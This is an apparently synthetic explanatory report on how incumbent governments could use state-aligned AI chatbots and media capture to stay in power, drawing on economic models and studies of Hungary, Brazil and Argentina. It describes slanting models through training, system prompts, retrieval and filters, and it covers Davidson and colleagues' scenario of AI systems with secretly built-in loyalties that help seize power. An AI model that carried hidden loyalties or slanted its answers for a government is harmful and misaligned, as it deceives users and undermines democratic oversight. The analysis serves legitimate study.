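# How incumbent governments could use state-aligned AI systems to stay in power

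## Incumbents, elections and the ways a government can shape AI

Governments buy AI systems for ministries and schools, license the systems that companies may offer to the public, run some of their own, and publish or suppress some of the text that commercial systems learn from. Meanwhile, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, according to a six-country survey cited by Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*, and they used it most often to look up information. A ruling party therefore has an interest in the answers voters get, and public powers it can use to influence them. When does using those powers become a way to stay in office?

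These chatbots run on a large language model ("model" for short), an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. A state-aligned AI system is one whose outputs or availability favour the government, whether through orders, contracts, ownership or training data.

### What office brings by itself

The incumbent is the party or leader now in office. Incumbency advantage is the extra support, or extra chance of winning, that comes from holding office rather than from performance in it. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that when the Democratic Party barely wins a seat in the US House of Representatives, its chance of winning that seat next time is 36 percentage points higher than if it had barely lost.

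Close elections are useful here because parties that narrowly win and parties that narrowly lose are alike on average, so a gap between them at the next election should come from having won the seat. Erikson and Titiunik (2015) point out that this party-level measure does not account for whether the winning candidate stands again. It also counts anything useful the winner did in office, so it is broader than the definition above.

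De Magalhães and Hirvonen (2026), in *Cross-country comparison of the Incumbency Advantage*, set out a simple model that keeps the parts separate. When candidate *a* faces candidate *b*, the vote share of *a* is

$$V_a = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\theta_a - \theta_b) + \gamma(I_a - I_b)$$

where θ is a candidate's quality, I is 1 for an incumbent and 0 for a challenger, and γ is whatever voters value that comes solely from having held office. If the two are equally good and γ is 0.03, the incumbent takes 53% of the vote. Office can also be a burden: De Magalhães and Hirvonen's estimates for 38 national legislatures, which use a close-election comparison of individual candidates, run from negative to highly positive. Slanted information is awkward to place in the equation. It comes from office, like γ, but it works by making voters overrate the incumbent's θ, and nobody can distinguish that from good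 government by looking at election returns.

A national government, unlike a single legislator, can move an election or change the conditions under which it takes place. Descamps and colleagues therefore measure how winning affects the chance of holding power after the term should have ended. Across national elections since 1945, narrow winners were 10 percentage points more likely than runners-up to hold power six months after the scheduled end of the term. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect had disappeared three years after the scheduled end. In established democracies, the advantage came from winning further free and fair elections. In less democratic regimes, it came mainly from manipulating the fairness and timing of elections. The next election came late or not at all in 17% of cases in the least democratic countries, compared with 2% in the most democratic.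 The estimates for autocracies may be less reliable because Descamps and colleagues found signs of manipulation in the close elections there, which means narrow winners and losers may not be alike.

### Entrenchment, media capture and informational autocracy

Similar figures can thus come from very different conduct. Lawyers call the objectionable kind entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use the term for impediments that make political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. A party that stays in office because it remains popular is not entrenched. Their leading example is from Wisconsin, where a Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions in 2011. These unions generally support Democrats, and the legislature exempted those that had endorsed the Republican governor.

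Levinson and Sachs take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences arose. By their definition, a government that misleads people into supporting it has not entrenched itself, because the majority gets what it wants. To address questions about information, entrenchment must be defined more broadly, as the use of public power to make a government less likely to lose office than it would be if voters' judgement were informed. This definition is harder to apply than a test of majority support, which can be counted, because nobody can observe what voters would have concluded had they known more.

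Election observers use a related concept, the abuse of state resources. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe advisory body on constitutional law, and OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring office, address it in their *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* (2016). The *Joint Guidelines* describe it as an "undue advantage" that parties or candidates obtain through official positions or government connections to influence an election. Whether a practice counts as abuse therefore depends largely on how "undue" is interpreted.

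Media capture occurs when a government gets formally independent media to withhold or slant news in the government's favour. The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, extends the term to control by "vested interests networked with politics". The standard example is Hungary after 2010, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz government reorganised the whole media system. Dragomir (2026), in *The Architecture of Media Capture*, lists four instruments: a compliant regulator, loyal management at the public broadcaster, state advertising for friendly outlets, and friendly owners who buy the remaining outlets. The advertising works without threats because editors can see which of their peers lose money after critical coverage.

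An informational autocracy holds power mainly by managing what citizens believe about its competence, with little open violence. In Alberto Fujimori's Peru, for example, the intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, document a broad shift toward this kind of rule. Among dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman also concede that the line between informational autocracy and low-quality democracy is blurry, and they describe Silvio Berlusconi's Italy as a mixture of the two. Because every politician wants to look competent, judging particular practices is more useful than classifying whole regimes.

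### A test for particular practices

Many of an incumbent's advantages are legitimate. Ministers appear on the news because they do things that matter, and a government that keeps queues short at the tax office deserves the votes it wins by doing so. One way to distinguish such advantages from entrenchment is to ask whether a practice would still help the government if voters knew about it and could compare other sources.

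If a ministry chatbot books clinic appointments, voters who learn exactly how it works will still be glad of the appointment. If the ministry instructs the same chatbot to leave out waiting times whenever someone asks about hospitals, that helps the government only while users are unaware of the instruction or have no other source of information. China's rule that AI-generated content must align with "socialist core values" is public, but knowing about the rule is of little help to a citizen who has no uncensored source to compare with the chatbot's answer.

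Under this test, a practice is entrenchment if it would stop helping the government once voters knew about it and could compare. If it would go on helping, the test cannot settle whether it is good service or another form of entrenchment. Wisconsin's union law, for example, would have helped its sponsors however well voters understood it, because it acted on the opposition's money and organisation rather than on anyone's beliefs. The same is true when a government uses AI surveillance to break up opposition groups.

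Chatbots make both conditions harder to meet. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that a newspaper's competitors can publicly challenge its false claims, whereas chatbot conversations are private and users have no common forum in which to contest a bias. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted posts, while only the user who met a refusal sees it. However, a user who doubts an answer can put the same question to a rival model in seconds, if the government has left one available.

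### How a chatbot's answer comes about

An AI system's answer passes through several stages, and a government could intervene at each one. Ball and Hackemann compare most of these stages by how much access and money an intervention requires and how deep the change goes.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text that developers collect, mostly from the web, and filter. A government could order developers to remove certain subjects, give them approved text, or censor the web before they collect from it. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, explains that China's rules in practice oblige developers to keep politically sensitive data out of training, and *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for them to use. Retraining a model from scratch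 is the most expensive intervention and the most fundamental, because a model cannot produce information that was missing from pretraining unless someone adds it later.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model answers, including what it refuses. Developers ask people to rate answers and train the model towards the preferred ones, or they train it to follow written guidelines. A government could dictate the guidelines, influence who rates the answers, or require the model to decline certain questions, as China does in its filing system for public chatbots. Post-training takes far less computing power than pretraining. The changes stay in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, though skilled users can often get round them or train them away.

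The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's question. A government can write the prompt for a chatbot it runs, or specify the prompt for one it commissions. Changing the prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but the control is shallow and can have unintended effects. Ball and Hackemann give the example of a privately owned chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's answers moved towards Musk's views, apparently after changes to the system prompt, but an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic output and praise of Hitler.

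Many chatbots search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the user's question, a step known as web retrieval. A government can influence this step without changing the model by blocking sites, having pages taken down or publishing large amounts of its own material. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) reports that authorities in Iran and Russia have combined extensive internet shutdowns with state-backed alternatives to censored platforms. A chatbot confined to such a network could retrieve only what the state allowed on it.

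The last stage is the output filter, a separate program that checks the model's answer and can block or replace it. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A government could supply the filter's list of forbidden subjects.

The stage also determines how far a restriction spreads. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so others can run and alter it. Liu and colleagues note that restrictions in the parameters come with every copy, whereas a restriction in the provider's own service, such as a filter, applies only to that service.

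### The four routes

At each stage somebody holds the controls. Developers decide on pretraining and post-training. The operator of the service, often the same company, decides on the system prompt, the retrieval and the filter. Publishers supply the text that goes into training and retrieval. A government can reach these people by four routes:

- Through purchasing, it can write conditions about a model's answers into its contracts, or take its custom away from suppliers that displease it.
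- Through licensing, it can decide which models companies may offer to the public and on what terms.
- Through direct control, it can own or operate a system and set the instructions and filters itself.
- Through influence over training text, it can fill the public record with favourable material, or empty it of unfavourable material, without ever dealing with a developer.

These methods closely resemble Dragomir's instruments. A government can use contracts as it would state advertising, licences as it would the broadcasting regulator, and a state-run assistant as it would the public broadcaster or a friendly owner. Influence over training text is different because it can be a by-product of media capture that has already happened. The relevant material is state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. State media text in general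 is plentiful. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million articles from state outlets.

Governments can also influence AI companies through subsidies, antitrust action, and access to chips, energy and public computing centres (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). None of these directly changes an AI system's answers, but each gives a company a reason to accommodate the government. Singh and Reuel's framework also covers companies that reinforce state power voluntarily, for example by amplifying propaganda through AI outputs.

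A model can favour a government even if nobody intended it to. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes censorship as a side effect of training on already censored text. An app that relies on a language model trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia, may pass on omissions that the app's makers never chose. Wang reports that developers in Uganda adapted Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to local languages. The resulting chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government, which had no part in training Qwen. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* summarises research by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that models from six American and Chinese companies were far less likely to criticise repressive governments than other governments, for reasons that remain unclear.

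A slanted answer therefore does not prove that the government ordered the slant. Slant can still be harmful without an order, because it can help the incumbent. It becomes entrenchment when the government uses its powers to produce the slant or to prevent its correction.

### What the evidence can show

A government's action affects votes through AI only if it changes an AI system's answers, those answers change what some readers believe, and some of those readers then vote differently. Most kinds of evidence bear on one or two of these steps.

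Formal theory shows the conditions under which a government can benefit from controlling information even though citizens know it has a motive to mislead them, but not how often those conditions hold. Statistical studies of controlled newspapers and broadcasters can measure effects on real votes, but their findings apply to chatbots only by analogy. Laws and contracts establish what a government may demand. To check whether a company complied, researchers use audits, which put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. A common score is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines.

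An audit can show that a model is slanted more easily than it can show why. Liu and colleagues stress that models from different countries differ in training data, architecture and developers' choices as well as regulation, so comparing Chinese with American models cannot isolate the effect of Chinese law. They learn more by giving the same model the same request and changing only the country it concerns. This shows what triggers a refusal, but not which stage of development produced it. Researchers can fill part of this gap by looking for state-coordinated text in the datasets developers use, then training a model further on such text to see whether its answers change.

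Persuasion experiments test the next step, whether slanted answers change opinions, by randomly assigning people to slanted or neutral answers and comparing their opinions afterwards. They can show that an answer changed minds under the conditions of the experiment, but not that it would affect an election. Election case studies examine the link from AI answers to election results, but each covers a single country where prices, scandals and the quality of the opposition also affected the vote, which makes the effect of AI hard to separate.

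## What theory predicts about governments and information

A newspaper that hides a scandal loses the readers the story would have attracted, so a government that wants the scandal hidden must make hiding it worth more to the newspaper than publishing it. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how much this costs the government. The model explains why governments can capture some media markets and not others, and with some changes it also applies to AI models.

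### The price of silence

The players are an incumbent, *n* media outlets and the voters. The incumbent is either good or bad, and voters cannot tell which when they vote, because some policies, such as a war or a large investment in infrastructure, take years to show their results. If the incumbent is bad, the outlets obtain proof of it with probability *q*. They can publish the proof or withhold it, but they cannot fabricate it. The audience for the news is worth *a* in total, and the outlets that publish share it equally. An outlet with nothing to report earns nothing. One report is enough to inform every voter.

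In the model, the incumbent knows what the outlets have found and privately offers each of them money or a favour to stay silent. Until 2003 the Fiat group, a car maker, controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and Besley and Prat point out that limits on Asian car imports would have served as well as a bribe. Some favours are harder to deliver than others, so the model includes a transaction cost τ, which means that the incumbent must give up τ euros' worth of money, effort or reputation to give an outlet one euro of benefit. Staying in office is worth *r* to the incumbent.

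Suppose there are three outlets and the audience is worth €10 million. If all three published, each would earn €3.3 million, so that looks like the price of silence. But an outlet that expects the other two to keep quiet can earn the full €10 million by publishing alone. It has good reason to expect this, because the incumbent gains nothing by paying only some of the outlets when a single report would inform everybody. Each outlet therefore holds out for what it would earn as the only one with the story, and silencing all of them costs *nτa*. The incumbent captures the media if

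$$n\tau a < r$$

If office is worth €100 million and τ is 1, silencing 3 outlets costs €30 million, and the incumbent pays. Silencing 20 would cost €200 million, so the incumbent does not try and the outlets publish. The break-even point is ten outlets. If the incumbent only had to replace the outlets' lost revenue, silencing them would cost €10 million in total regardless of their number, and a diverse press would offer no protection.

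Transaction costs can outweigh numbers, as the same example shows when τ changes:

| Outlets | τ | Cost of silencing all of them | What the outlets do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | €30 million | Stay silent |
| 20 | 1 | €200 million | Publish |
| 3 | 4 | €120 million | Publish |
| 20 | 0.4 | €80 million | Stay silent |

τ is high in a country where the law limits what ministers can hand out and prosecutors may investigate. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private companies with many shareholders. They also expect foreign owners to be more independent than domestic ones.

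Voters in the model know that a bad incumbent would buy the media's silence if it were affordable, but they still keep the incumbent when the press is quiet. If they voted out every government with a quiet press, buying silence would be pointless, outlets would publish whatever they found, and a quiet press would become a sign of good government. When the incumbent has captured the media, good and bad governments both get a quiet press, so voters learn nothing from it and have no reason to replace the incumbent. Suppose half of all politicians are good and *q* is 0.6. With independent outlets, 30% of incumbents lose office and the chance of good government in the next term rises from 50% to 65%. With captured outlets, no incumbent loses office and the chance stays at 50%. Knowing that the press can be bought does not help these voters, because they need the particular story it withheld. Being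 able to compare sources therefore matters as much as disclosure.

In an extension of the model, the incumbent chooses how much to steal. A more watchful press catches a larger share of theft but also deters some of it, so the number of scandals can go up or down. Besley and Prat conclude that countries without scandals have either very independent or very pliable media. In another extension, outlets decide how much to spend on investigation, and the incumbent pays off only the well-resourced ones because the others have found nothing damaging.

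In Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries, chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They call this correlation crude. They also acknowledge models in which competition makes bias worse because readers want their opinions confirmed or reporters have their own ideologies. Having many outlets therefore protects against government capture, but not necessarily against slant in general.

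### From newspapers to AI models

Besley and Prat's model is about newspapers and television. The extension to AI that follows, which is not theirs, replaces media outlets with suppliers of AI models, and scandals with truthful, sourced answers about the government's failures.

Licensing lowers *n*. A government that cannot afford to silence 20 suppliers can license 3 of them and keep the other 17 out. In the example above, this cuts the cost of silencing suppliers from €200 million to €30 million, and the excluded companies get nothing. Licensing probably lowers τ too, because the licence can itself be the payment. A minister can renew it with a signature, and it may be worth the whole national market to the company.

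Open-weight models raise *n*, the number of outlets, because a government cannot easily find, pay or threaten everyone who runs a copy. But twenty apps built on the same open-weight model count as one outlet if the omissions are in the model's parameters, as the Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen illustrates. A copy without web search also cannot report last week's scandal, so the government can ignore it, as it can ignore an outlet that has found nothing in Besley and Prat's model.

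The number of suppliers may also matter less than it did for newspapers, because *a* is probably smaller. Scandals sell newspapers, but few people would cancel a chatbot subscription over one evasive answer about a minister, even if they noticed it, since they mostly pay for other things. If *a* falls from €10 million to €1 million, silencing 20 suppliers costs only €20 million, and a government could afford to capture a market that would otherwise have stayed independent. A company that sells worldwide may demand more money, because customers elsewhere could leave if they learned that it censors answers for one government.

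The assumption that one report informs every voter is also doubtful because, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, chatbot conversations are private. A government could then silence only the one or two suppliers that most voters use. The remaining suppliers would gain little from answering honestly, because their competitors' users would not know that they were missing anything. This changes if journalists or researchers publish comparisons of different models' answers, because one honest supplier can then publicly embarrass the others.

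### Propaganda, co-optation and force

In Besley and Prat's model, the incumbent can only hide bad news and has to face an election. In *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), the ruler has more tools, and citizens overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent.

Citizens cannot observe the ruler's competence directly, so they infer it from their own living standards, from state propaganda, and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. The elite can see an incompetent ruler's failings. The ruler can spend money on making propaganda more convincing, censoring the media, co-opting the elite (buying its silence with jobs, contracts or bribes), or police to put down a revolt.

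A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how citizens might combine these signals. Suppose they start by giving the ruler an even chance of being competent, and that living standards fall in 20% of years under competent rulers and 60% of years under incompetent ones. After a bad year, the chance that he is competent drops to 25%. What the elite's silence does next depends on how citizens interpret it:

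- If citizens are sure that the elite would expose an incompetent ruler, silence convinces them that he is competent.
- If they think an incompetent ruler has an even chance of silencing the elite, silence raises their estimate to 40%.
- If they think he would certainly silence it, their estimate stays at 25%.

Censorship helps a ruler most when citizens underestimate it. A government therefore has reason to prefer a chatbot that gives a bland, plausible answer over one that refuses to answer, because a refusal shows citizens that something is missing.

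Guriev and Treisman's earlier working paper on the same theory, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, describes when rulers use censorship, co-optation and propaganda. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, because a ruler does not need to censor an editor who has accepted a government contract. Both make propaganda more effective, because fewer people contradict it. A ruler's circumstances do not fully determine which of the two he uses. Members of the elite may fail to coordinate, so the same country could settle into a regime that co-opts its elite or one that censors it. In a regime that censors, the ruler spends relatively more on censorship and propaganda when the economy does badly.

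Citizens revolt only after they decide that the ruler is incompetent, so a ruler who keeps convincing them otherwise has little need for riot police. This fits the decline in political killings that Guriev and Treisman documented among newer dictators.

In this theory, persuasion can keep an incompetent ruler in power, and may even improve his reputation while living standards fall, but only if economic shocks are not too large. State-aligned AI could make propaganda cheaper and keep the elite's warnings from people who ask a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper, but it cannot change what people pay for bread. It would probably help a government most on matters that citizens cannot check against their own lives, such as corruption or the conduct of a war.

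Elected incumbents face much the same problem, except that citizens can remove them by voting instead of rebelling. Because voting is far less risky for citizens, persuasion is more urgent for elected governments.

### Replacing the people rulers depend on

A ruler who can no longer persuade the public still needs police officers who will obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. They do not use a formal model, but reason step by step about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. In April 2025, they stressed that their argument depended on systems much more capable than those of the time.

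Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, stall or leak. In 1973, for example, two senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one person, that check on power would be gone.

Leaders have an obvious interest in military AI systems that obey them, and often a respectable argument for building them, since the head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces. It is also hard to specify when a system should disobey. Davidson and colleagues ask what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or other emergency could push governments to deploy systems before anyone has settled such questions. A plotter would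 not need to automate a whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene.

Much of this work concerns seizures of power rather than elections. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that obey a single commander, loyalties that developers secretly build into AI systems, attackers who hack an army's autonomous weapons, and a private force built in secret. Someone other than the incumbent could benefit. They think an AI company's executives are the most likely to be responsible for secret loyalties.

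Other parts of the argument apply to a government that intends to keep holding elections:

- **Selective enforcement.** Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce tax or planning rules to the letter against opponents.
- **Loyal replacements for officials.** Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.
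- **Better political strategy.** A leader with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to plan campaigns, target disinformation and find legal loopholes.
- **Less dependence on taxpayers.** A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies, as some governments do from oil, has less reason to keep citizens prosperous.

Apart from the disinformation, these would work even if voters were perfectly informed, as Wisconsin's union law did.

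The argument's most uncertain assumption is that the systems would obey. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make government AI follow the law, and a system that reliably refused illegal orders might be a stronger check than an official who needs to keep their job. Their proposals therefore concentrate on how developers train models and what government contracts allow. Selective enforcement is harder to prevent this way, because each tax inspection of an opposition donor may be lawful, and the abuse becomes visible only when someone compares who was inspected with who was not. For elected incumbents, this seems the most plausible part of the argument, because it requires neither illegal orders nor military robots.

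### The dictator's dilemma

Officials and journalists also tell a government things it needs to know. When they stop, a ruler faces what the political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear him, the less he can learn about what they think of him. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes how autocrats try to avoid this problem, for instance with opinion polls that only officials may read. Those who fail can be surprised when a small protest suddenly grows, as happened in East Germany in 1989 and in Tunisia before the Arab Spring.

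The historian Yuval Harari has argued that AI would solve autocrats' information problem by letting them process everything their subjects say and do. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI is more likely to worsen it. Machine learning depends on data, and in an autocracy officials falsify data to protect their careers while citizens censor themselves. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can complain publicly. Where they cannot, its errors persist and its output increasingly reflects the leader's own assumptions.

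Farrell later called the essay's statements "plausibility claims" and pointed to a more rigorous test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that self-censorship in such data made it hard to train a system to recognise dangerous talk in a crisis, and that adding more of the same data hardly helped. Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which was uncensored, improved accuracy significantly. A government can therefore partly correct the problem by using what people say on platforms it does not control.

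*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds an argument that holds even with good data. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are genuine threats, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they create new opponents, and if they raise the threshold for flagging, they miss real threats. Better systems reduce these errors, but the trade-off remains as long as dissidents are rare and keep adapting.

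This is a strong objection to predicting who will rebel, but a much weaker one to slanted chatbots. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at filtering content with predictable cues, and a chatbot that avoids a list of forbidden subjects does not have to predict anybody's behaviour. A government that ran a popular assistant might also ease its dilemma by reading users' questions, because people may ask a chatbot things they would never post in public, at least until they learn that the government is reading them.

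*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* identifies another drawback of repression. In its formal model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore picks subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Although the model is not about AI, it shows where the arguments of Davidson and colleagues and of Farrell and colleagues conflict. If an AI adviser could be both loyal and competent, the dictator would no longer have to choose between the two. Such an adviser has no career to protect, so it might pass on bad news that a minister would hide. But it would still depend on reports from officials who do have careers to protect, and a leader who demands a loyal system may well get one that tells him what he wants to hear.

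Elected incumbents have better information, because they can learn from honest elections, independent pollsters and a critical press that they are losing support. The more they weaken these sources, the more they face the dilemma, and Fidesz's misreading of Hungarian voters in 2026 may be an example. But a misinformed ruler does not necessarily fall. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Iran's cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, and that the regime survived them through extreme violence.

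### Predictions that evidence can test

If Besley and Prat's reasoning carries over to AI, chatbot answers should favour a government more where it permits few suppliers, and most of all when they come from companies that depend on its licences or contracts. Researchers can test this by comparing models from companies the government can pressure with models from companies it cannot. Counting critical answers is not enough, because a government may attract few either because it is honest or because it is well protected from criticism. Researchers can also track which suppliers governments pressure. Governments that pressure every supplier presumably fear that one honest answer will spread. If they pressure only the largest, the privacy of chatbot conversations has probably removed that fear.

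Guriev and Treisman's theory implies that governments that rely on censorship will tighten their control of AI answers when the economy weakens, so AI systems should then refuse more political questions. Slanted answers should change opinions more on corruption or foreign policy than on prices, which people see for themselves. Any electoral benefit from slanted answers should shrink in a deep recession.

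The argument about replacing people is harder to test while the most capable systems are new to government. Early evidence for it would be a rise in inspections, fines and prosecutions of opponents after an agency automates its work, with no similar rise for the government's supporters. The dictator's dilemma predicts that the governments with the tightest control of information will misjudge their own support the most. If governments that buy surveillance AI face fewer protests, and the protests that still occur surprise them no more often than before, the dilemma is weaker than Farrell and colleagues suppose.

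## Statistical studies of controlled media and purchased surveillance

Governments licensed, paid and silenced newspapers and broadcasters long before chatbots existed. Sometimes they did so unevenly. One town could receive an independent television channel while the next could not, or a newspaper changed owners from one month to the next. Economists and political scientists have used these accidental differences to separate the effect of a government's action from everything else happening at the time.

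### Radio licences in Brazil

Brazil's community radio stations have a range of one kilometre and formally belong to neighbourhood associations and other civic groups. By law they must avoid political campaigning, but some have announced on air which candidate they "belong" to. In a small town such a station may be the only local broadcaster. Boas and Hidalgo (2011), in *Controlling the Airwaves*, asked whether sitting on the town council helps a politician get a licence, and whether the licence then helps the politician win votes.

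To answer the first question, they took candidates who had applied for a licence after the 2000 or 2004 council elections and compared narrow winners with narrow losers. The ministry approved about one in six applications from the narrow losers. Winning raised the approval rate by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on how close an election had to be to count. The samples are small, with 384 candidates in the widest comparison and only 33 in the narrowest, which gives the largest estimate. They found no difference between winners and losers in earlier approvals, which the election result could not have affected.

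The Ministry of Communications issues the licences, but members of the national Congress can speed up an application for a town councillor who will support them at the next election. Boas and Hidalgo cite figures from the first two years of President Lula's government, when the ministry approved 35% of applications that a legislator had sponsored and 8% of the rest. *Unveiling the Political Influence in Brazil's Community Radio Licensing* (2024) reports that endorsed applications were 2.14 times more likely to succeed. These two comparisons are weaker evidence than the close elections, because legislators may sponsor the better applications.

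The second question is harder to answer because close votes don't decide who gets a licence. Boas and Hidalgo instead paired each of 311 candidates who had a licence before the campaign with a similar candidate who had applied without success, matching them on party, past votes, occupation and the character of the town, among other things. Licence holders received 0.39 percentage points more of the vote, a large difference in a Brazilian council race, where the unlicensed candidates averaged 2.36%. They were also 6.8 percentage points more likely to win, on a base of 24%, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

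Boas and Hidalgo concede that the pairs probably differ in ways their data do not record. A candidate with good connections in the capital, for example, might get both licences and votes more easily. Some of the gain may also come from repetition rather than slant, since Brazilians vote by typing a candidate's five-digit number into a machine and a friendly station can repeat the number all day. The evidence that holding office helps politicians get licences is therefore much stronger than the evidence that having a licence wins them votes.

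Officials did not have to censor these stations because they chose who ran them. A government that licenses AI models could do the same by approving the companies it trusts.

### Advertising and corruption coverage

Governments can use state advertising to influence existing outlets. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) compared how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007 with how much government advertising each paper carried. When monthly advertising was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, corruption coverage was lower by 0.23 of a front page per month. This is 18% of a standard deviation in coverage, a moderate effect. According to Nieman Lab's summary of the study, the papers also broke fewer corruption stories when government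 money was plentiful, and the two larger papers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, were less sensitive to it.

The correlation between scandal coverage and lower government advertising could arise without any official trying to punish anyone. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, point out that a scandal sells newspapers, which makes advertising space in them more attractive to private firms and more expensive. The government might then buy less of it in months when there is a scandal.

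Szeidl and Szucs used private firms as a benchmark for state advertising in Hungary. If the national lottery and the state utilities buy space for ordinary commercial reasons, their choices should move roughly in line with those of private advertisers. The study followed the 500 largest private advertisers and the 200 largest state-owned ones from 1994 to 2016. For most of that time the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, belonged to Lajos Simicska, Viktor Orbán's former college roommate. Under left-wing governments, state-owned firms divided their advertising between this paper and its left-wing rival much as private firms did. Under right-wing governments, the share they gave to Simicska's paper rose by 37 percentage points relative to private firms.

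A right-wing government might just want to reach right-wing readers. Three sudden changes make that explanation hard to believe:

| Event | Share of state-owned firms' advertising going to the affected outlets | Private firms' share |
|---|---|---|
| Orbán returns to power in 2010, a year after Simicska's group bought several billboard companies | Rose from 30% to over 80% | Stayed below 30% |
| Simicska's business partner buys *Metropol*, a free newspaper, in 2011 | Rose from 20% to 50% in a month | Hardly changed |
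| Simicska and Orbán fall out publicly in February 2015 | Fell from 60% to 20% in Simicska's two dailies | Did not change |

The readership of a free paper distributed in the underground does not change within a month, and billboards have no editorial line that could appeal to a conservative minister. The billboards also helped Fidesz directly. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, the share of its billboard advertising that Fidesz placed with Simicska's companies was 31 percentage points higher than the share private firms placed there, while the other parties' share was 22 points lower. No such gap existed before he bought the companies.

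To see what the government received in return, Szeidl and Szucs listed corruption scandals and counted the articles that mentioned them. After Simicska lost the state's advertising, the share of such articles in his paper *Magyar Nemzet* rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to another right-wing daily that he did not own, and ended up about 70% above that daily's share.

The news portal Origo moved in the opposite direction. Its editor lost his job in 2014, allegedly because the government objected to an investigation. Origo still belonged to the Hungarian subsidiary of a German telecommunications company at the time. Its corruption coverage then fell by half a percentage point relative to its main rival. In 2016 a business group linked to a cousin of the central bank's governor bought the portal, and coverage fell further, to 1.65 points below its original level relative to the rival.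 State-owned firms increased their advertising on Origo after both changes. The first change suggests that foreign ownership, which Besley and Prat expected to make outlets more independent, is not a reliable safeguard.

State advertising and ownership often changed together, so it is hard to tell whether an outlet held back criticism of the government to get advertising or because its new owner supported the government. In the version of the study published in 2021, Szeidl and Szucs use a statistical model of owners' decisions to separate the two effects and conclude that both mattered. They also find that state advertising affects who owns media companies, because it makes a company worth more to an investor who supports the government than to other investors. This part of the analysis depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the shifts in advertising are visible in the raw data.

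The 2017 version estimates that buying favour this way was wasteful, with the government paying about $1.90 for each dollar's worth of connected advertising. The government kept buying it despite this extra cost, which corresponds to τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model. Szeidl and Szucs did not measure whether the missing corruption stories won Fidesz any votes.

### The price of television in Peru

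Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief who bribed Peru's television stations for President Fujimori, made recipients sign for their money and filmed them taking it. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts and videotapes from 1998 to 2000 to compare what he paid for different kinds of cooperation.

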